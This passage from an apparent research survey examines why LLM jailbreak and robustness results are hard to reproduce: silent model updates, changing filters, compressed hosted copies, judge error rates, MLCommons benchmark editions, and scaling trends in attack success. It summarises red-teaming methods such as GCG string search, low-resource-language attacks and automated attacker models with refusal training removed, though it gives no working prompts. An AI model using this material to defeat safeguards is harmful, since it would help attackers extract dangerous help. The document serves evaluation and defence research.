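A closed system can meet one of these requirements but not the others. For example, a provider might keep a snapshot unchanged but forbid outside testing, or allow outside testing but replace the model every month.

### Running the same test again

Some variation between runs is harmless. Most products choose each word partly at random, so an unchanged model can refuse a request on Monday and comply with it on Tuesday. Suppose a tester tries $n$ requests once each in two runs, and the true attack success rate is $p$. The standard error of the difference between the runs is at most

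$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A rerun reproduces a score if the two scores differ by no more than chance would explain. For 200 requests and a success rate of 10%, the standard error of the difference between two runs is about 3 percentage points, so scores of 8% and 12% are compatible with no change in the rate. This error is smaller if some requests nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail.

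Changes to the system itself are harder to allow for. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially between March and June 2023. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model kept the same name throughout, so researchers can no longer repeat a test from those four days.

Dated snapshots are supposed to prevent this. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, set out what a name would have to do. They call a model name $i$ stable over a set of contexts $C$, such as a range of dates or users, if

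$$r(i; c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

where $r(i; c)$ is the configuration that responds in context $c$, and $s$ is one fixed configuration. The configuration includes the weights, the standing instructions, the filters, the software and the hardware. If the name isn't stable, a safety claim may be true of the system that the team tested, but later readers can't tell which system that was.

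Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, four of them dated snapshots, from one account and with the randomness setting at zero. OpenAI's older programming interface attaches a label to each response, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Each dated snapshot returned between 37 and 163 different labels. Even on the most consistent snapshot, the most common label appeared on only 18.8% of responses, so two responses picked at random would have had the same label less than a fifth of the time.

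This shows that outsiders can't use the label to confirm that they are testing the same system, but not that the safeguards keep changing. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the label covers, and a move to different hardware might produce a new label without affecting any refusals. OpenAI has since deprecated the label and left it out of its newer interface.

There is more direct evidence that safeguards change. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, present 542 biology prompts by 15 experts. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, and should answer the other 144. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports what happened when the organisation reran the test on models whose names had not changed:

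| Model | Measure | Earlier run | Later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless prompts answered | 37.3% | 56.7% |

With this many prompts, chance would rarely produce changes of this size. The change in Opus 5.5 took a week, and its refusal rate on hazardous prompts hardly changed. In the first Gemini run, the refusals came from the model itself. In the second, the interface blocked nearly all the refused prompts, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. Most other models have been steady since regular testing began in October 2026. The prompts are plain requests, so the results don't show how jailbreak success changed, but a jailbreak study of Gemini 3.1 Pro would have faced different safeguards depending on its date.

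### Repeating another team's test

To reproduce a result, a second team has to know which model the first team tested. Evertz and colleagues found that 53 of the 72 security papers they examined (73.6%) didn't give enough detail to identify the model precisely. Another nine had the problem in part, and none of the papers discussed it.

To see how much this matters, the team ran the secret-key test described earlier on every snapshot OpenAI then offered of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 1,000 attempts on each.

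| Model | Snapshot | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 4.63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.56% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 1.81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | January 2024 | 2.13% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.01% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.10% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0.20% |

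A paper that reported only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could be referring to either of two versions, and the newer one was more than three times as easy to break as the older. The differences between versions of GPT-4, and between versions of GPT-4 Turbo, are small enough to be chance, so a missing date does not always ruin a comparison. Extracting a key is also a different task from getting harmful help, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a jailbreak test.

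A closed judge has the same problem. In another experiment, the team used GPT-4 models to detect hateful posts on social media. A June 2023 snapshot caught 82% of them, while a January 2024 preview caught only 41%, apparently because it applied a stricter definition of hate. If a benchmark's judge changed that much, the attack success rate could halve without any change in the model under test.

Two teams can get different scores even when they test the same model. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the published success rates of some of the attacks they considered for the MLCommons benchmark. One reason they give is that studies define success differently. Some count any response that isn't an explicit refusal, while others require the response to fulfil the harmful request. They also note that some of the attacks were several years old, and that the models in the original papers may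 have been easier to break.

### Whether the conclusion holds for the next version

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and several generations of the open-weight Llama and Qwen models. They tested jailbreaks with three automated attacks that revise their prompts based on the target's responses, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. They also tried to make the models misclassify text and choose false answers over correct ones.

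| Family | Most resistant to jailbreaks | Less resistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2023 | June 2023 and January 2024 |
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | June 2023 against two attacks, April 2024 against the third |
| GPT-4o | November 2024, on most measures | May and August 2024 |

Only GPT-4o fits the idea that newer versions are safer. Comparing the June and November versions of GPT-3.5 shows an improvement, as Mazeika and colleagues found with HarmBench, but much of it was gone in the January version. The November version was also the worst of the three at classifying altered text. Liu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's new safety systems caused both results, but they can't check this from outside the company.

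The Llama models did not improve steadily either. Among the smallest ones, Llama 2 resisted all three attacks best, and Llama 3 did worst against two of them. Anyone can check this result by downloading both models and repeating the test.

Evertz and colleagues also found the January version of GPT-3.5 weaker than the November one, although they used different attacks and a different goal. So two teams can reproduce a conclusion about which version is stronger even when their numbers aren't comparable. Evertz and colleagues could not check the June 2023 version that Liu and colleagues had tested, because OpenAI no longer offered that snapshot.

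Liu and colleagues also ran weekly tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late January 2024, using the models' undated names. On 16 February, OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one. The release notes mentioned the change, but programs using the name would have switched automatically. Scores on several classification tasks changed sharply that week, some up and some down. GPT-4, whose name still pointed to the same snapshot, barely changed. The team didn't have time to run the jailbreaks every week, so the weekly results don't show whether jailbreak resistance changed at the same time.

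### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

Open weights solve these problems only for people who run the model themselves. Many testers pay a hosting company instead, since the largest models need expensive hardware. MLCommons chose ten open-weight models hosted by Together AI and lost two when the company changed its offering shortly afterwards. Maple and colleagues had planned to test five smaller and five larger models but ended up with only three smaller ones, so their average Resilience Gap for that group is based on three models.

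This loss is less serious than the retirement of a closed snapshot, because MLCommons or anyone else can still download the two models and test them on other machines. But the results may not match those the host would have given.

Hosts often compress models or alter the software to save money. The MLCommons test, for example, used a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 7B. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI products, compared 103 hosted versions of six open-weight models with copies it ran itself (*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1*, 2026). Of the hosted versions, 24 were significantly less accurate than the firm's own copy. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, chance would explain only about five. The index measures tool use, reasoning and recall from long texts, so it doesn't show whether the 24 were also easier to jailbreak.

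The secret-key experiment suggests that compression can make a model more or less robust. Evertz and colleagues tested compressed copies of Code Llama and two other models. Fewer bits mean heavier compression.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B from Ollama | 1.61% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7B from TheBloke | 13.88% | 29.59% | 6.64% | 11.22% |
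| Llama 3.1 8B from Ollama | 32.33% | 16.87% | 10.04% | 21.18% |

The team concluded that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable. This holds for Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, but the 2-bit copy of Llama 2 from Ollama was the hardest of its group to break, perhaps because compression had damaged it too much to repeat the key. Since no general rule corrects for compression, a later team needs to know which copy the first team used.

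### Testing whether the model has changed

When a provider doesn't report changes, outsiders can look for them statistically. One approach compares a product with its own past. *You've Changed* (2025) collects large samples of a model's text at different times and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For some measurable feature of the text, such as average word length, the test compares the share of texts that fall below each value $x$ in the old sample, $F_1(x)$, and in the new one, $F_2(x)$. It then takes the largest gap:

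$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

If the gap is larger than chance would produce, the model or something around it has probably changed. The method could also detect subtle prompt injections and, when several models supply the responses, changes in the mix of models.

Another approach compares the product with a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) sends a prompt to the product once and to the tester's own copy many times. The tester scores all the responses and records the rank of the product's response. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should spread out evenly. The method needs full access to a copy of the model, so it works for a hosted open-weight model but not for GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

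A good test also has to allow for the many legitimate ways of serving the same model, as the test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does. Its false alarm rate stayed within the designed limit on each of 26 honest services running in a standard way. With a few hundred requests, costing cents, it detected a service that sent 10% of requests to a different model.

Substitution on that scale could matter a great deal for a robustness score. If a share $q$ of requests goes to a substitute, the attack success rate becomes

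$$(1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

where $a$ is the rate for the advertised model and $b$ the rate for the substitute. With $a = 5\%$, $b = 50\%$ and $q = 10\%$, the score is 9.5%, nearly double the true figure for the advertised model.

These tests can miss changes that matter in robustness research. A dishonest provider might recognise the test's prompts and send only those to the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests based only on a model's text could fail against some countermeasures, and that the probabilities a model assigns to its words gave stronger guarantees. But many providers don't reveal those probabilities. A test may also miss a change that is too small to detect with the number of prompts used.

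A more basic problem is that a provider can change a model's safeguards while leaving most of its behaviour the same. For example, adding a filter that acts only on biology requests would leave responses about cooking or history unchanged. An identity test with ordinary questions would probably have missed all three changes that SecureBio found. To detect such changes, testers have to keep sending prompts near the boundary of what the model refuses, as SecureBio does, and risk an account ban.

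Ristea and Mavroudis also discuss a solution that would need the provider's help. The model would run in a sealed part of the hardware, which would sign each response with a key tied to that exact configuration. Any change to the configuration would then be visible, including a new filter if it ran inside the sealed part. This would require special hardware and key management that AI companies don't yet have at commercial scale, and users would still have to trust the provider to set it up honestly. It also couldn't bring back a retired system.

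### Refusals by the interface and refusals by the model

A later team will find it easier to explain a changed score if the first team recorded which part of the system refused. Suppose an interface blocks a share $b$ of attacks, and the model gives a harmful response to a share $m$ of those that get through. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = (1-b)\,m$$

A product scores 10% if it has no filter and its model breaks on 10% of attacks, or if its filter blocks 80% of attacks and its model breaks on half of the rest. In the second case, the score could rise to as much as 50% if the provider relaxes the filter, even with no change to the model.

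Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a Safety Index on 1 December, separates refusals by the interface from refusals by the model. The index combines five tests, one of which uses common jailbreak techniques. It scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

The index tests closed models through their providers' interfaces, including any filters, and runs open-weight models locally without filters. This fairly reflects what an attacker would face with each kind of model, since an attacker can download open weights and run them without filters. It doesn't show which company trained its model to refuse better, because only the closed models have filters to help them. Counting the model's refusals separately from the filters' blocks partly helps, but nobody knows how the model would have responded to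 the blocked requests.

Some providers supply the necessary information with each response. *RefusalBench* tested 19 models on biological research prompts in May 2026 and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% came with the same safety-policy code, which suggests that the refusals came from the system around the model. A team that saved only the text of the responses would lose that code.

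### Who may test, and what they may publish

Another team may not be allowed to repeat a test. Looking for harmful responses breaks most providers' usage rules, and terms of service were one reason MLCommons left out closed models. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, of FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

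OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's grading. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has fixed. Researchers may also be unable to tell a second company that the same attack works on its model. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and got only an automated response.

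Anthropic has a more open arrangement for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful responses and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports and notify every affected company. It would resemble CERT/CC, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

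Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and would gain from wider access, but the restrictions are easy to confirm from the programmes' published terms. The proposals would make jailbreak research more open, but some results would still not be reproducible. If researchers publish only after the company has patched the attack, other teams will learn about it after it has stopped working. They could repeat the original test only if the company kept the unpatched version and let trusted researchers use it.

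According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early snapshot of a model before release. Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their findings so that the company could try to reproduce them and compare them with its own results on the early and final versions. This is a real check, but it happens in private, so the public still has to trust that the company released the system the institute tested, or that it reported any important differences.

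### What a report should record

Evertz and colleagues ask researchers to give the exact snapshot or access date of a closed model, and the compression level and file version of an open-weight one. Maple and colleagues also record the settings, software versions and dates of their runs. For a robustness test of a closed product, a later team would need at least the following:

- The provider, product, interface and dated snapshot, along with the region and type of account. For an open-weight model, the report should instead identify the exact file, its compression and the host.
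- The date and time of each request, any configuration label or error code that came back, and any log showing that a different model responded.
- The standing instructions, randomness setting, response limit and any tools the model could use.
- The harmful requests and the attacks, including the number of tries and the version of any attacker model. A team that has to keep its attacks secret can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text, so that a reviewer can later confirm that nobody has changed them.
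- Results for the plain requests from the same days, ideally with a set of harmless requests on similar topics. Both help show whether a filter has become stricter.
- Separate counts of blocks by the interface, refusals by the model, empty responses and harmful responses.
- The judge's version, instructions and threshold, and its error rate against human labels.
- The number of repeated runs and how much they varied.
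- Any special access, such as an exemption from account bans, and any right the provider had to see or veto the results.
- The full responses, in a secure archive if they are dangerous.

The saved responses may be the most valuable item on the list. Once a provider retires a snapshot, nobody can attack it again, but another team can still rescore its old responses with a better judge to check the original count of harmful responses.

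## Whether scores from different years can be compared

Stored responses let a later team correct an old score. Many readers also want to use old scores to find out whether models are getting harder to jailbreak. A shared benchmark name doesn't make scores from different years comparable, because a new edition often changes the test as well as the models.

Let $S(m, E)$ be the average attack success rate of a group of models $m$ on edition $E$, where an edition includes the requests, attacks, settings and judge. Suppose one year's report gives $S(m_1, E_1)$ and a later one gives $S(m_2, E_2)$. The change between them has two parts:

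$$\left[S(m_2, E_2) - S(m_1, E_2)\right] + \left[S(m_1, E_2) - S(m_1, E_1)\right]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the new and old models' scores on the new edition. The second is the difference between the old models' scores on the new and old editions. Readers can't separate the two without $S(m_1, E_2)$, the old models' score on the new edition.

### Noise at each stage of a test

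The second bracket can be large even when changes to a test look minor. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) identifies sources of error in the datasets, the attack settings, the way models generate responses and the judges.

Most public datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often test on only part of one, sometimes as few as 40. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A drop from 50% one year to 42% the next, with 150 requests each time, could easily be due to chance.

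To see how much attack settings matter, the team ran the GCG string search against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests, using several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The setups differed in the conversation format, the precision of the stored weights and the text GCG could use. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and was 47% in a further run without the model's standing instructions. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, but someone who saw 85% in one paper and 47% in another might mistake the effect of the setup for an improvement in the model.

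Many automated attacks try to make the model begin its response with a fixed phrase. A model that normally starts its responses another way is harder to steer, so a new model could score as more robust than an older one just because its writing style has changed.

Most studies, including HarmBench, have the model always pick its most probable next word, which can hide harmful responses that a real product would sometimes give. Studies also differ in whether they judge one response per request or every response produced during a search. Judging every response creates more chances for false alarms.

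Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's judge with one from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark, on 5.27 million responses. The two judges' results differed by up to 25% depending on the attack and 24% depending on the model, apparently in percentage points. The gap varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a constant.

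If an automated judge makes more errors on one model than on another, it can change the conclusion of a comparison. In a published comparison on StrongREJECT's 313 requests, an automated judge rated about 87.5% of responses from OpenAI's o1 as safe and about 78.9% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). (Beyer and colleagues estimated these percentages from a chart.) When people judged the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge had been too harsh on both models, but more so on Sonnet.

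Beyer and colleagues also present the case for tolerating some noise. Small tests need few resources and can reveal a large effect, and research on image generation advanced quickly despite flawed measures. Those are good reasons to keep running small studies, but a ten-point change in scores between two years is smaller than several of the differences the team found without changing the model.

### Software errors

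*AdversariaLLM* (2025), for which Tim Beyer is also the contact author, presents a toolbox with tested versions of 12 attacks. In its example of GCG on Llama 2 7B, correcting software errors raised attack success by "up to 28%" with the same weights, requests and attack. The text doesn't give the two success rates behind that figure.

For that attack and model, the earlier study by Beyer and colleagues reports a rate of 63% with a version of GCG that did not account for an invisible space at the start of the model's responses, and 91% with the corrected version. The difference is 28 percentage points, or 44% in relative terms, so the later figure is very probably in percentage points too. A tester who used the faulty version one year and the corrected one the next would conclude that an unchanged model had become much weaker.

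Other errors are harder to notice. Some conversation formats automatically insert the current date, so a rerun a year later sends the model slightly different text. Running several prompts at once can also change the responses, even when the model always chooses its most probable next word. With standard software, only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses under this rule matched those from running each prompt alone. The toolbox raised that to 71%. HarmBench relies on the same rule to get the same responses from the same weights, so its runs may be less repeatable than intended. The effect on attack success could still be small, since two differently worded responses can be equally harmful.

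### Responses that comply without helping

Researchers have also become stricter about what counts as a successful attack. Early studies often counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that many such responses were useless to an attacker. They tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate on GPT-4 for an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, but got mostly vague or incoherent responses. Nguyen and colleagues also tried rarely spoken languages on Vicuna, and 31 of the 50 final responses translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

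StrongREJECT gives each response a score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and for how convincing it is, and the benchmark rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A non-refusal rated 3 for specific and 5 for convincing scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. A non-refusal rated 1 for both gets a score of 0, the same as a refusal.

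Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Scores based on looking for refusal phrases were 0.484 too high on average, while StrongREJECT's were 0.012 too high. Switching from refusal phrases to StrongREJECT would have lowered the average score by about 0.47 for the same responses.

The team also found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tend to make responses worse. They showed this with Dolphin, a model whose safeguards had been trained away, so refusals could not explain the result. The same jailbreaks lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

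Graded scores also complicate comparisons over time. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the responses gave full help or that all of them gave partial help, so it isn't an attack success rate. To get a rate, researchers usually count the responses that score above a threshold.

Scores labeled "StrongREJECT" can also come from different judges. Souly and colleagues ran the scoring instructions on GPT-4o mini and also trained a small open-weight judge for people who worried that a hosted model might change. Beyer and colleagues used the small judge, and Nguyen and colleagues gave the instructions to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) used a newer Qwen model, which agreed with human labels on 89.5% of responses in one dataset and 93.0% in another.

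Mu's results for another judge, the same Qwen model with JailbreakBench's instructions, show how errors can hide a trend. This judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the 330 responses in the second dataset. People had found 73 successful jailbreaks. The published error measures imply that the judge reported about 85, of which about 55 were real. The two totals are fairly close because the 18 jailbreaks the judge missed offset many of its 30 false alarms.

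How far a judge's false positives and false negatives offset each other depends on how many responses are harmful. If the true attack success rate fell from 22% to 5% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the measured rate would fall only from 26% to 15%, a drop about a third smaller than the true one.

### The MLCommons gap in 2025 and 2026

MLCommons intended its jailbreak benchmark to support comparisons over time. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, used one judge for every system and every kind of harm in version 0.5, partly for this reason. A year later, version 1.0 had changed every main part of the test:

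| | Version 0.5, October 2025 | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Plain requests | 1,200 in 12 categories | 264 in 11 categories |
| Attacks | Publicly known attacks | A new, secret selection of known attacks |
| Judge | Part of the judge from an earlier safety benchmark | A new group of models, rating two scales |
| Average Resilience Gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

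Maple and colleagues decline to treat the lower gap as progress, and their results suggest that the average depends a lot on which models are tested. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the figure for version 0.5. Since the overall average was 7.57, the five larger models must have averaged slightly below zero. If the two smaller models that MLCommons lost before testing finished had matched the average of the other three, the overall gap would have been about 10 points, even though no model would have been less robust.

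In version 0.5, MLCommons found no system that did better under attack than on plain requests, but three of the eight systems in version 1.0 did. MLCommons didn't name the systems in version 0.5, so outsiders can't check whether any model was tested in both versions.

### What the judge's error rates imply

The judge's errors are a further problem. When Maple and colleagues tested it on responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. They chose it because it misses few harmful responses, and such judges tend to produce more false alarms.

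Let $p$ be the true share of harmful responses. If those error rates held across the benchmark, the judge would flag

$$\text{observed rate} = 0.836p + 0.379(1 - p)$$

Even if every response were safe, this would give 37.9%. The observed rate under attack was 18.65%, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{0.1865 - 0.379}{0.836 - 0.379} \approx -0.42$$

The two error rates can't both hold for the benchmark as a whole, because a share can't be negative. If the judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses, it flagged at most 18.65% of the safe responses under attack, less than half the rate in the labelled set.

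The labelled set is probably unrepresentative. Its 859 responses came from only 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 systems, and it left out two attacks the team added later. Nine people labelled an initial 40 responses, and each of the others had one labeller. The set may also have contained a larger share of ambiguous responses than the benchmark did. Plain refusals are easy to judge, so a judge could have a high false alarm rate on difficult responses but a low one overall.

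The Resilience Gap depends heavily on the judge's error rates, which nobody outside MLCommons can determine. The table shows the true rates of harmful responses that would produce the observed 11.08% on plain requests and 18.65% under attack, assuming the judge misses 16.4% of harmful responses throughout.

| False alarms, plain requests | False alarms, under attack | True harmful rate, plain | True harmful rate, under attack | True gap |
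|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 13.3% | 22.3% | 9.1 points |
| 5% | 5% | 7.7% | 17.4% | 9.6 points |
| 10% | 10% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 10.3 points |
| 2% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 0.6 points |

If the judge's false alarms are equally common with and without an attack, the published gap is somewhat too small, but if they are more common under attack, the attacks may have done almost nothing. These false alarm rates are invented, but Maple and colleagues say that responses to attacks are harder to judge than those to plain requests. Testing each request with and without an attack therefore doesn't remove the judge's errors.

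MLCommons considers the judge stable enough for grades, which are based on the ratio of each model's unsafe rate to that of a reference model. Missed harmful responses cancel out in this ratio if the judge misses the same share for both models, but false alarms add to both rates and pull the ratio toward 1. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5% for the reference model and 20% for another model, which should therefore be graded "Poor". If the judge misses 16.4% of harmful responses and flags 10% of safe ones, the measured rates will be 13.7% and 24.7%. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.8, and the model is graded "Fair" instead.

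MLCommons could estimate the true rate by having people check a random sample of the benchmark's own responses. In an invented example, 60 of 100 flagged responses turn out to be harmful, as do 2 of 100 that the judge passed. The estimate is

$$0.1865 \times 0.60 + 0.8135 \times 0.02 \approx 12.8\%$$

with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Sampling plain and attacked responses separately would show which row of the table is closest to the truth. People make mistakes too, but nine reviewers agreed well on whether responses were unsafe, scoring 0.88 on a measure of agreement.

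### Linking one edition to the next

Benchmark builders have several ways to connect editions. Each deals with a different part of the problem, and closed models limit some of them.

| Method | What it helps measure | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and attacked versions of each request | The effect of the attacks | Yes, if the provider's terms allow testing |
| A fixed reference system | Performance relative to one unchanged system | Yes, but the reference itself should be an open-weight model |
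| Requests and attacks shared between editions | The effect of replacing the other items | Yes, but the provider may have seen the shared ones |
| Old models rerun on the new edition | The difference between old and new models | Only while the provider offers the old snapshot with the same safeguards |
| Stored responses rescored by the new judge | The effect of changing the judge | Yes, even after the model has gone |

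Rerunning old models on the new edition is the most useful method because it supplies the missing $S(m_1, E_2)$. Suppose lower scores are better, and the 2025 models scored 30% on the 2025 edition while the 2026 models scored 24% on the 2026 edition. If the 2025 models score 42% on the 2026 edition, the 2026 models are 18 points better on that edition. If the 2025 models score 20%, the 2026 models are 4 points worse.

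It is safer to run both editions of a benchmark on the same closed products in the same week, because a provider may retire a snapshot or change its filters. AIR-BENCH Live compared old and new prompts on 14 models, and repeating that comparison for each edition would allow this.

Sharing items between the old and new tests takes less work, since the builder has to keep only part of the old test. Improvement only on the shared items would suggest contamination or patching. The shared items must also still count as harmful under current rules. Souly and colleagues point out that OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses, so a request that once broke its policy might now be allowed.

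A reference system is useful across editions only if it stays the same. For version 1.0, MLCommons chose the smaller model with the second-best score on plain requests. Applying that rule to a new group of models could produce a different reference, which would change the meaning of "Good." An open-weight reference can stay in use for years if testers also keep its software and settings the same.

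Nguyen and colleagues advise measuring the effect of a new judge by having the old and new judges score the same saved responses. The responses must be saved in full, because one cut off after a few sentences may not show whether the model went on to help.

Rescoring old responses with a new judge is less reliable for adaptive attacks, because many of them stop as soon as the original judge marks a response as a success. If the new judge rejects that response, the attack might still have succeeded on another try, so the rescored success rate may be too low. Rescoring also can't show how a retired model would have handled attacks invented later.

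For version 1.1, MLCommons plans to change all four parts again, with a new judge, requests from its hidden set, more attacks and a new way of choosing systems. This time it could measure the effect. It kept the responses from version 1.0, so the new judge could rescore them, and all eight models tested then are open-weight, so it could run the new edition on them. The closed models it hopes to add will have no earlier MLCommons jailbreak scores to compare with.

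## Whether present tests will still work on more capable models

Linking editions shows how this year's models compare with last year's. Developers and regulators also want to know how robust future models will be, and a reliable forecast from smaller or earlier models would save them a lot of testing. Such a forecast works only if robustness changes predictably as models improve and the test keeps measuring the same thing. There is some evidence that robustness changes predictably under fixed conditions, but much less that it does so in commercial products.

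### Size, training and attack effort

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked two families of open-weight models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (500 million to 14 billion). Most of their tests used classifiers, so software could check whether an attack had changed the answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had got the example right beforehand, so that a small model's ordinary mistakes would not look like a lack of robustness.

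Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the GCG string search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to break than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models were better at resisting attacks on StrongREJECT's harmful requests. The team thinks this is because those models had safety training, and larger models learn more from each example. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found in 2026 that how much size helped depended on the type of attack.

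Training classifiers on attacked examples helped at every size. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. However, the protection depended on where the attack string appeared. The training used strings at the end of the text. Large models kept most of their protection when the string moved to a point 90% of the way through, but no model reliably did when it moved to the start.

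Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. Let $D$ be the computation spent on training against attacks, and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For each model size, the relation was roughly

$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, quadrupling spending on defence would only double the attacker's cost. But larger models were more expensive to attack for the same spending on defence. If that continued, defence would eventually become cheaper than attack. This prediction extrapolates a long way from spam classifiers with fewer than 12 billion parameters.

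### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied jailbreaks that one language model writes for another. They removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models so that these would agree to act as attackers. The 29 targets included Llama, Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 models, and closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used four attack methods and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries per request.

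They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of knowledge and reasoning. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the fitted relation is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{attack success rate}) = k\,\delta + b$$

The logit stretches the ends of the percentage scale, so a rise from 95% to 98% counts as a bigger step than a rise from 50% to 53%. The median values across targets were $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. With these values, an attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests against a target as capable as itself.

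The formula shows how much a benchmark's result can depend on its attacker. These rates are calculated for invented models that score 60% or 80% on the exam:

| | Older target (60%) | Newer target (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older attacker (60%) | 31% | 8% |
| Newer attacker (80%) | 71% | 31% |

A benchmark that kept its old attacker would show a large improvement, from 31% to 8%, while one that upgraded the attacker along with the target would show no change. Neither would show that the older model, which may still be sold, had become much easier to break. A tester has to run both attackers on both targets to show all of this.

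The best evidence that forecasting works is that the curve for Qwen2.5 closely matched the results for closed reasoning models that the team had not used to fit it. But four early Llama models were far more robust than expected from their exam scores, and the team left them out of the median. The team suspects that these four had unusually heavy safety training, which later Llama models apparently lacked, since they followed the general trend. To predict the next model's robustness, a forecaster would have to know how much safety training it will get.

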